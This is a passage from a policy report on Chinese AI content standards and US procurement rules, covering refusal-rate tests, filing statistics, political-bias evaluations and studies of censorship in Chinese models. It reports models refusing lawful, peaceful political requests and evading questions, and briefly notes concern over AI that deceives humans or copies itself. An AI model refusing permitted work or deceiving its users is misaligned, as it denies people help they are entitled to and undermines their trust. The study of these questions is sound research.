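Both versions use the same figures, but TC260-003 presents all of them as requirements. The 2025 standard puts the 90% pass rate in its main text and the table's other figures in an appendix "for reference". The whole standard is also formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise expected the draft to become binding in practice because companies file their question banks and keyword lists with the regulator.

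The 2025 standard is looser in some other respects. TC260-003 required companies that build on another firm's model to use one already filed, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. The 2025 standard has no such clause. TC260-003 also required providers to act against a user who entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas providers now choose the number. But the 2025 standard adds rules for models that run on a phone, which must screen their answers against a keyword list and update the list when the phone is online.

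TC260-003 also urged companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these risks. The numerical tests were always mainly about content. Bit Wise notes that the draft national standard dropped the passage on these risks.

### Scoring a model

Suppose Quillmoor is preparing its chatbot for filing. It samples one website and finds that 7% of the material is prohibited, so it drops the site. It filters the remaining data and checks 4,000 items by hand, of which 3,872 (96.8%) are clean. It then checks a larger sample with software and finds that 98.4% is clean, so the training data pass.

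Next, staff read the model's answers to 1,000 questions and find 927 (92.7%) free of all 31 risks. Software grades its answers to another 1,000 and clears 914 (91.4%). Both results are above 90%.

The model then refuses 288 of 300 questions that it should refuse, or 96%. But it also refuses 21 of 300 that it should answer, or 7%, including one about the borders of a province. It fails because the limit for refusing questions it should answer is 5%, or 15 questions.

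Quillmoor trains the model to answer more freely. The second version wrongly refuses only 12 of the permitted questions (4%), but it refuses 283 of the forbidden ones (94.3%), two fewer than the 285 it needs. A third version refuses 287 of the forbidden questions (95.7%) and 14 of the permitted ones (4.7%), which meets every threshold.

The provincial office may still want a higher score. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to refuse at least 97% of the forbidden questions because provincial offices often demand more than the standard does. Quillmoor would need four more refusals to reach 97%. It also has a statistical reason to aim above 95%, since a model that refuses exactly 95% of forbidden questions in the long run would score below that on a random 300 more than 40% of the time.

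Averages can also hide a serious failure. If Quillmoor's main bank contains 2,000 questions and only 50 concern subversion, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test has the same weakness. With the minimum of 20 subversion questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model could answer all of them and still refuse 96% of the sample. Officials seem very unlikely to clear such a model, so the government's own testing probably matters more than the company's scores.

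Missing a threshold does not automatically end an application. Under TC260-003, Quillmoor could have reported the refusal result as "does not conform" and explained how it planned to fix the problem. Overall, it would then have partially met the requirements. If it did the assessment in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance would have had to sign the report.

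### Filings and enforcement

The number of filings has grown quickly:

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's additions gives the 2024 figures. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports the August totals and notes that they do not equal the number of models or companies. In September and October 2026, 224 applications completed registration but only 133 services completed the full filing, which suggests that much of the growth now comes from companies building on models that officials have already cleared.

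The regulator publishes only successful filings, so the counts do not show how many applicants failed or gave up. In May 2024, the Chinese technology news site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed the filing. Officials had not necessarily turned down the rest, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

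App stores help enforce the rules. In July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, as 解 and 赵 (2023) recount in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The store told developers they lacked the permits required to operate in China. Huawei's store now checks specifically for AI filings.

The authorities have also run yearly campaigns. Shanghai's 2025 campaign had six targets, including unregistered AI services, and officials there had about 2,700 AI agents taken down, according to TechNode's *shanghai cracks down on illegal ai content on major platforms* (2025). MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* reports that the first phase of that year's national campaign dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The first phase in 2026 dealt with four times as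 many. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for that phase, starting with failure to file and including unsafe training data and poor management of open-source models. Officials also took down nine open-source datasets, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*.

These sources don't report how many of the 14,000 products in the 2026 total lacked a filing. The figure shows that officials are active, but not what share of unfiled services they catch.

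The second phase, which targeted harmful content, dealt with about 2,400 more websites and apps by early September. Xinhua's report on that phase (2026) describes AI agents that produced pornographic conversations. Operators that refused to correct such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

Officials have meanwhile extended the rules to new products. Special rules for AI that imitates human companionship took effect on 15 July 2026. They forbid companies to deliberately blur the line between person and machine, or to design a service to replace real social contact or make users dependent. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that on the same day the regulator announced that seven AI services that run on phones had completed their filings. Apple's and Samsung's were among them, so foreign companies can complete the process. By November, Apple had extended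 its filing to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

These requirements still rest largely on "interim" measures. In July 2026, China's main economic planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law, which could give the filing system a firmer legal basis or replace it.

### What a refused company can do

Formal refusals are rare, if they happen at all. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that it is not really possible to "fail", because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time. Six months of requests for changes could damage a start-up as much as a rejection, because it has to keep paying staff and renting computing power.

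While it waited, Quillmoor could build its app on a filed model and use the lighter registration, although it would be selling another company's model. It could also license its own model to businesses for internal use. Or it could launch abroad first, which Bit Wise suggests some Chinese developers may do.

A legal challenge looks much less promising. The Interim Measures do not provide for an appeal. China's general administrative law lets a company ask for an official decision to be reconsidered or sue over it, but a request for another round of changes may not count as a decision. The company would also be suing the body whose approval it needs for its next model.

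### The case for the system

The stated aims of the Interim Measures are the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the protection of citizens' rights. The Measures call for equal emphasis on development and security. *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (杨, 李 and colleagues, 2026), a report from Renmin University in Beijing, presents this approach as a middle path between light regulation in the United States and strict regulation in the European Union.

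The most persuasive official argument is that providers should be responsible for what their models produce. More than 700 million people in China use generative AI, and a developer can correct a harmful pattern in a model far more easily than users can protect themselves from it. Chinese law already holds publishers responsible for what they print, so exempting chatbots would let a publisher escape its duties by having a machine write the text.

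Many of the listed harms would also worry people outside China. Xinhua's examples from the 2026 campaign include fake footage of disasters, face-swapped videos of public figures and disturbing cartoons aimed at children. But the regulator chose which cases to publicise, so they provide little evidence of how often it acts against political speech. Carnegie concluded in 2023 that information control was a central goal of all three of China's main AI regulations, although each contained many other provisions.

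### Objections to the values and the tests

Writing the ruling party's values into law does not show that they are right, because a valid and carefully enforced law can still protect a mistaken view. Public acceptance of those values is also weak evidence when people cannot freely hear the objections, and the Interim Measures ban some of those objections. This weakens a possible defence of the system, that someone has to settle a society's public values and most Chinese people accept these. A chatbot that may not make the case against the socialist system cannot help its users judge whether that system deserves their support, and tests find that many Chinese models do avoid such subjects. An American president's idea of "ideological dogmas" is no more correct for being official, but the US order lets companies sell the public a model that disputes it.

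The standard's idea of accuracy has a related flaw. It calls for answers that fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge is a reasonable test for a medical chatbot, but testing against mainstream perception would count against a true statement that most people disbelieve.

Vague terms also cause practical problems. A cautious company will block an accurate account of a food safety scandal because it might "harm the nation's image". The 5% limit on wrongful refusals is supposed to discourage this, but the company writes the test questions itself and can leave out any it would rather its model not answer.

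Other critics doubt that the standard achieves its own aims. Companies ask the questions and grade the answers themselves, and almost none hire an outside assessor. The standard does not require them to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. An anonymous technology worker cited by Bit Wise says that companies can train on prohibited data and conceal it. CSET questions whether officials can enforce the stricter provisions, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models. Officials address some of this criticism by testing the model themselves and not only reviewing the paperwork, but testing a model's answers cannot establish which data it was trained on.

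Some observers, including the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, find the system more flexible than its text suggests. Bit Wise's interviews partly support this view. Some lawyers thought that even under TC260-003 a company could use an unfiled foreign model if it retrained the model enough and showed that the result complied. One lawyer said that the regulator was struggling with the volume of filings and considering full reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce costs for companies, and Beijing's two-month average suggests that the promise had some effect.

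The same flexibility lets officials be stricter than the written standard, as when a provincial office expects 97% instead of the required 95%. Bit Wise's sources described procedures that changed every few months and differed between similar companies. A company on good terms with its provincial office may find this easier than a rigid rule, but officials can refuse to let a company they distrust launch, whatever its score.

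## Do US purchasing conditions change the models everyone else uses?

US purchasing conditions have probably not changed the models everyone else uses much so far. Large US developers now publish tests of political bias and train their models to present both sides, but at least some of this work began before July 2025, and they have commercial reasons to continue it. Outside tests in 2026 still placed most US chatbots left of centre. A larger effect is still possible, because a company may value the administration's goodwill far more than the company's federal contracts. Agencies had also only begun to write the principles into contracts when researchers ran most of these tests.

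### How a condition could spread

The most obvious way for US purchasing conditions to affect other users is through cost, because each extra version of a model needs its own testing, security checks and maintenance. If Quillmoor had to retrain its model to satisfy the Army, selling the retrained model to everyone might be cheaper. The Brennan Center predicted this kind of spillover in *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025). It expected a student researching climate change with ChatGPT to get much the same answers as an Environmental Protection Agency employee assessing grant applications.

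Contractors could spread a purchasing condition beyond government. A consultancy that builds a tool for a federal department may use the same model for its private clients, and GSA's June draft would have made contractors pass some terms down to their suppliers. The draft met strong resistance, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia objected that publishers of open models often have no relationship with the government and could not meet the terms, so agencies would lose access to their models. Palantir called the terms incompatible with normal commercial practice. These objections led GSA to drop most of the neutrality wording about a month later.

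A company may also want the government's favour for reasons unrelated to any contract, such as a merger review or a pending regulation. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that Apple's chief executive recently gave President Trump a plaque on a 24-karat gold base and that Amazon paid $40 million to license a documentary about Melania Trump. A company that spends money on goodwill might adjust its model for the same reason, though neither of these examples involved a chatbot.

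Finally, a test that one customer requests can become an industry norm. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests. A vendor that scores well may publish its score, and other customers may then expect similar scores from its competitors. Developers would then train their public models to score well, even if no contract covered those models.

### Keeping a change inside the government

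The order makes it easy for vendors to limit a change to the product they sell the government. They can show neutrality by disclosing a system prompt, and a system prompt affects only the product it comes with. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) argues that OMB's memo assumes reading a prompt is enough, because the memo leaves prompts out of its section on model evaluations. Quillmoor could therefore write a neutral prompt for federal users and leave its public chatbot unchanged.

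Such a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on 70 political statements, with and without instructions to adopt one of 12 ideological personas. The instructions explained roughly 88% to 93% of the variation in the answers, and the choice of model explained less than 3%. The personas were deliberately partisan, so a mild instruction to be balanced would have a smaller effect.

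Companies also had separate government products before the order. According to the technology blog ragTech, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on 16 June 2025, which included ChatGPT Gov and a limited offer of custom models for national security. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, the same month. ragTech describes these products as sunk investments that put companies under pressure to comply. They also make it cheaper to comply through a separate government product, because the company already maintains one.

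However, government products do not always use a different base model from public ones. OpenAI for Government offers the company's most capable models in a secure environment, so if a correction required retraining a model, the public could end up using the retrained version too. Claude Gov is weak evidence of the order's effect because OMB's memo exempts national security systems.

### When is it cheaper to change everything?

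Suppose Quillmoor's model breaks a purchasing condition. The company has three options. It can refuse to change the model and lose its government revenue, G. It can build a separate version at cost F. Or it can change its main product and accept a commercial loss, L, which includes the cost of the change and the customers who leave because they preferred the old model. (Strictly, G should be the profit on government sales, since Quillmoor would also save the cost of serving them.)

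Quillmoor will choose whichever option costs least, so it changes the model for everyone only when L is below both F and G. The figures in this table are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

| Situation | G | F | L | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt is enough | 40 | 2 | 25 | Separate version |
| The model needs retraining | 40 | 60 | 25 | Change everything |
| It needs retraining and customers dislike the result | 40 | 60 | 90 | Refuse |
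| The contract is tiny | 1 | 2 | 25 | Refuse |

L can also be negative. If most customers prefer the changed model, Quillmoor would gain from the change with or without a federal contract. Such a change is not spillover, even if it happens just after the government announces a condition.

Quillmoor's choice can also depend on the value of official favour, V. If officials judge Quillmoor by its public chatbot, a separate government version would satisfy the contract but lose their favour, so it would cost F + V, while refusing would cost G + V. In the table's first row, a V of 30 would raise the cost of a separate version from 2 to 32, so Quillmoor would change everything instead, at a cost of 25. If officials cared only about the version they bought, a separate version would keep their favour and still cost 2.

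The value of G is hard to estimate. OpenAI's $1 deal and xAI's 42-cent deal bring in almost no direct revenue. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, and the Brennan Center describes them as a way into larger, multiyear contracts. G therefore depends mostly on future sales. F can be very low when a few paragraphs of instructions are enough. Nobody outside the companies knows L, but a developer with a huge public audience has good reason to fear annoying it. When F is low, contracts alone should rarely change the public product.

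V could be much larger than G. According to the Brennan Center, Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts after falling out with Elon Musk, but later backed down. In 2019 Amazon sued over a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract that had gone to Microsoft. It alleged that the first Trump administration was retaliating against Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, whose newspaper had criticised the president. A court dismissed the suit after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon a share, so the allegation was never resolved. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use its models, is a more recent reason for other developers to worry. If a company thinks officials will punish it for something outside the contract, a separate government version of its model offers little protection.

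### Computers and green buildings

US government purchases have changed a wider market before. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency created the Energy Star label for computers and monitors that used 30 watts or less when inactive, about 70% below normal use. Manufacturers saw little demand for these products. According to Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012), one large company's marketing department had told its developers not to bother with low-power modes.

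In April 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the Energy Star requirements, and gave them 180 days to comply (White House, 1993). By the end of 1994 buyers could choose from more than 2,000 qualifying models, and all the major manufacturers had joined the programme. Clinton openly meant the order to influence other buyers. Its preamble calls the government the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment and says it can speed up the move to efficient machines (*Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment*, Federal Register, 1993).

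The timing suggests that the order helped, but there was no comparison group. The label was already a year old, and makers of battery-powered laptops were developing power-saving features anyway. The account also comes from the programme that ran the label.

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) provides better evidence from California. Some cities required their own new public buildings, but not private ones, to meet LEED, a private standard for green construction. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of these cities with 180 that had no such policy but had similar populations and shares of Toyota Prius cars, a proxy for environmental concern. They then counted the private buildings that developers registered for LEED between 2001 and 2008.

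Each year under a policy was associated with 2.1 more private registrations, an increase that Simcoe and Toffel put at 30%. Registrations also rose by 12% in neighbouring cities that had no policy, which makes it less likely that city officials were simply favouring green projects. However, when the researchers compared the same cities before and after adoption, the increase was no longer statistically significant in the adopting cities, although it was in their neighbours. Matching also cannot rule out unmeasured differences between cities.

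They argue that the policies solved a coordination problem. Developers were waiting for architects and builders to learn the LEED standard, while architects and builders were waiting for customers who wanted it. Public projects gave them their first customers, and more local professionals then qualified in LEED. The response was no stronger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the policies merely made people aware of a standard they already wanted.

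Language models differ from computers and buildings in ways that make spillover less likely. A computer maker would have needed separate hardware to limit the change to government machines, and few private buyers would object to a monitor that switches itself to low power. A chatbot company can limit a change to government users with a new system prompt, which costs little, and customers disagree about which political answers are better. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government's share of purchases is small, the direct benefits are few, or the technology is mature. The federal share of chatbot sales is probably small.

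Political-bias testing is closer to the LEED case, because developers have no shared test and may be waiting for one another to adopt one. If the government preferred a particular test, that test could become the industry standard. For now, agencies can accept whatever tests a vendor already runs.

### The companies' own bias tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias within four months of the order. The first was OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), on 9 October. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from an angry liberal wording to an angry conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

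- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias, but that figure is a weak measure of bias on topics like abortion because it includes conversations about non-political topics like recipes and spreadsheets.

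Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) followed on 13 November. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, the two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

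These comparisons are not quite fair. Claude had a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The judge was also a Claude model, which could have favoured Claude, although GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness judgments 92% of the time. Brookings objects that OpenAI and Anthropic reveal too little about their tests for outsiders to check them. That is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI, but Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions.

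Neither company mentions the order in its post. OpenAI's stated reason is that people will use ChatGPT to learn only if they trust it to be objective. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and hopes the industry will adopt a shared standard. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Both explanations could be true, since a company can make a change for its customers and time the announcement to please the government.

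### Did the public models move?

Brookings tested seven chatbots in 2025 with two political quizzes and compared the results with a 2024 study. Among mainstream chatbots, it found a meaningful shift to the right only in Grok, and only on one quiz. The other quiz still classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which places models in role-played political scenarios, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok averaged about −8, which was not statistically different from zero.

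The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a widely shared test that the Washington Post ran in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The figure was 70% for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time.

The results depended heavily on how the Post asked its questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication with two of the models. The Post limited answers to 30 words and set other style rules. It also included questions on which few Republicans would take the supposedly right-wing side, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

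| Test | GPT-5.5, left side only | Claude Opus 4.8, left side only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Under a stricter measure, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's still showed at least some preference for the left, even when they gave both sides. A federal buyer could call GPT-5.5 badly biased or fairly balanced, depending on which version of the test they used.

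In a later study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used judgments of real policies instead of a quiz. Consumer chatbots from Mistral, Google and Anthropic scored 40 actions by the last four administrations from −5 (very harmful to the country) to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The average score was +2.65 for the Obama administration's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for the first Trump administration's and −2.95 for the second's. These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have made their public chatbots flatter the president, but they do not prove bias, since some policies do more harm than others.

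Smaller changes are easier to find. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version, and the models hedged more over time. All three companies sell to the government, so the study cannot show whether companies without federal business changed less.

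### What came before the order

Several changes that might look like responses to the order began earlier. Anthropic says it has trained Claude on traits such as political objectivity since early 2024 and has reported bias tests for its models since February 2025. OpenAI describes its October test as the result of months of work. An earlier study, summarised in PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, found that newer versions of ChatGPT had moved to the right but remained on the libertarian left overall. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) also found newer versions less left-leaning, but most of the versions it compared came out before July 2025.

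Grok's best-known change also came before the order. In July 2025, shortly before Trump signed it, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day a new version named low fertility rates instead. Musk's own opinions explain that change better than federal purchasing does.

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) gives an anecdotal counterexample, but the timing makes it weak. Its researchers noticed changes in how forthright GPT-5 was about politics and in how Claude 4 expressed compassion, compared with the earlier models they had interviewed before the order. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, two months before the order. OpenAI released GPT-5 only about two weeks after it, which left very little time to retrain the model in response.

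Companies might have anticipated the order. Trump had attacked left-wing bias in technology for years, and a developer could have started adjusting its models after his election in November 2024. It would then have been responding to general political pressure, and the purchasing condition might have added nothing. Other officials were also applying pressure. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025). Those letters concerned answers given to the public, so making a separate version for the government would not have resolved the complaint.

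Customers give companies another reason to change. Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. In the cost model, L may be negative for a modest move towards balance.

Models also change for no visible reason. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen et al., 2025) followed 12 models for more than 100 days and found both gradual drift and sudden jumps, some unexplained. Vasilyev found that Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, with almost no sign of a change in the interface. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in August 2026, researchers cannot go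 back and question an old chatbot. They can therefore only study periods when somebody was already recording the answers.

A convincing test would compare companies that want federal contracts with companies that do not, before and after the order. The existing data allow only a crude version of this comparison. In the Post's test, DeepSeek and OpenAI had similar results, even though DeepSeek has no realistic prospect of US federal sales. Mistral, a French company, ranked the four administrations in the same order as the American models. These results fit the view that shared training data and similar methods matter more than federal purchasing, but a few models tested at one point in time are too little evidence to establish it.

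### Self-censorship or a product specification?

Critics expected companies to censor themselves. On the day Trump signed the order, Senator Edward Markey urged the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, to fight it. His letter (Senator Markey's office, 2025) calls the order an attempt to use purchasing to push political viewpoints on technology companies. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (The Star, 2025) made a similar prediction two days later. The concern is that a company cannot know which answer will anger an official, so it will steer its model away from whole subjects.

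Brookings adds that small developers would suffer most, because they cannot easily absorb the cost and legal risk. The cost model supports this, since a start-up may be unable to afford a separate version and would then have to change its only product or give up federal work.

The evidence for self-censorship is mixed. When Brookings gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 quiz questions about its own political preferences, it refused much more often than its predecessor. In Anthropic's test, which mostly asked for help with arguments and analysis, the same model refused only 3% of the time. A chatbot can decline to say how it would vote and still explain both sides of an election. The extra hedging that Nogueira and colleagues found may be caution about politics or an honest response to uncertain questions.

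Defenders see the order as a limited specification of what the government will buy. They argue that a government office needs software the public will trust, and that a company that dislikes the terms can sell to everyone else. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as an instruction to agencies about which models to procure. Evidence from public chatbots so far mostly supports this view, since several still give answers that lean left and, in Vasilyev's study, are harshly critical of the administration's policies.

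But the same White House statement presents the order as "protecting Americans from biased AI outputs", and the order begins with how Americans of all ages will learn from AI. Less biased answers for federal employees would do little for most of those people. The administration therefore seems to want some spillover, as Clinton did in 1993, though this doesn't mean the order requires it.

The Brennan Center worries that officials might threaten a company's federal contracts if an offensive answer from its public chatbot went viral. They would then be using those contracts to control a product the government had not bought. Quillmoor could feel forced to change the model it sells to everyone, even if its government version were perfectly neutral.

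## How far do China's rules change what models say, at home and abroad?

Chinese models refuse far more political requests about China than US models do, and the answers they do give can be slanted or false. The rules are probably a major cause, but nobody has yet separated their effect from the effects of censored training data and ordinary company caution. Some of the restrictions are in the models' weights, so they also affect people abroad who download a Chinese model or use a product built on one.

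### The same questions, different models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five US models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

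When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No US model refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. But Baichuan and ChatGLM were completely inaccurate only about 8% of the time, much like the US models.

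Most of those models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed. These are the shares that the models refused in English:

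| | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the city was Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

Across all three settings, the Chinese models also refused 60% of requests for help organising people, compared with 33% of requests for help expressing an opinion. They refused 54% of organising requests even when the aim was to *support* the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors worried more about collective action than about criticism.

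Refusal counts can miss many evasive answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country fell from 62 points to about 20. But the models also evaded more questions without openly refusing, for instance by recommending official channels. These evasions made up 23% of the Chinese-language answers and 2% of the English ones, which explains only part of the difference between the languages.

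The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, measures how often a model's answers agree with Communist Party talking points. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to the technology site iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for US models. In a later evaluation, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, but with very few in Spanish or Arabic. The two evaluations are not comparable because CAISI used a larger set of questions for Kimi.

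CAISI has an interest in the outcome. The US commerce secretary used its DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's political results are also getting old, and its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers only capability and cost.

On many subjects, Chinese and Western models differ little. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap on 30 less sensitive questions about China, covering topics that Chinese search engines don't block. Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with equally harmful nonpolitical ones. The Chinese models' extra caution was 18 points greater on the political requests, but 24% of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded. In the Washington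 Post's test on American politics, DeepSeek leaned left about as often as OpenAI's model.

Chinese models also answer some sensitive questions. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages. The newer Qwen3 refused some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Qwen3 aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang in English, but cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi.

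### Weights or filters?

A company can restrict what its model says by training it to refuse, which changes the weights, or by adding a filter to its own service. The filter doesn't affect people who download the weights and run the model elsewhere, but a restriction trained into the weights is in every copy. Chinese officials also test models without their filters, so companies have a reason not to rely on filters alone.

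Researchers can sometimes recognise a filter from the way an answer fails. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, Qwen3 Max returned server errors on sensitive prompts, probably because a filter blocked the prompts before they reached the model. Filters in DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite answers, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes erased the whole conversation.

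Downloading a model and running it without the company's service is more informative. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, describes a study, R1dacted, that did this with DeepSeek-R1 and found that the restrictions remained.

Colville and colleagues compared two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking. The downloadable version followed the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version on Moonshot's international website, which could search the internet, gave more balanced answers on some of these subjects. On other subjects, including China's international reputation, it began to answer from foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. The weights therefore seem to contain a slant that web searches partly correct, while a filter blocks some answers. But Moonshot had also trained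 the website version further, so the comparison cannot show how much the searches contributed.

Researchers can also look inside the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal pattern in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it calls Chinese government alignment. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains one model to match another's internal activity on ordinary text, then looks for topics where the two still differ. In a version of Qwen2.5 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, sensitive Chinese politics stood out more than any other group of topics. This suggests that some of the sensitivity to these topics appears before post-training, though it does not show that anyone intended it.

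Many published refusal rates combine refusals by the model itself with blocks imposed by its provider. Pan and Xu queried the models through their providers' APIs, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals. Anzen Research, which audited the open-weight Kimi K3 in 2026, warns that some of its own refusal figures partly measure the provider's behaviour. Such figures show how often users of a hosted model are refused, but they can overstate how often a downloaded copy would refuse.

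### Removing the restrictions

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so outsiders could try to change its behaviour without training a new model. One group identified the parameters most closely associated with censorship and removed them. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the group reported that the edited model answered sensitive questions and kept most of its performance on standard tests.

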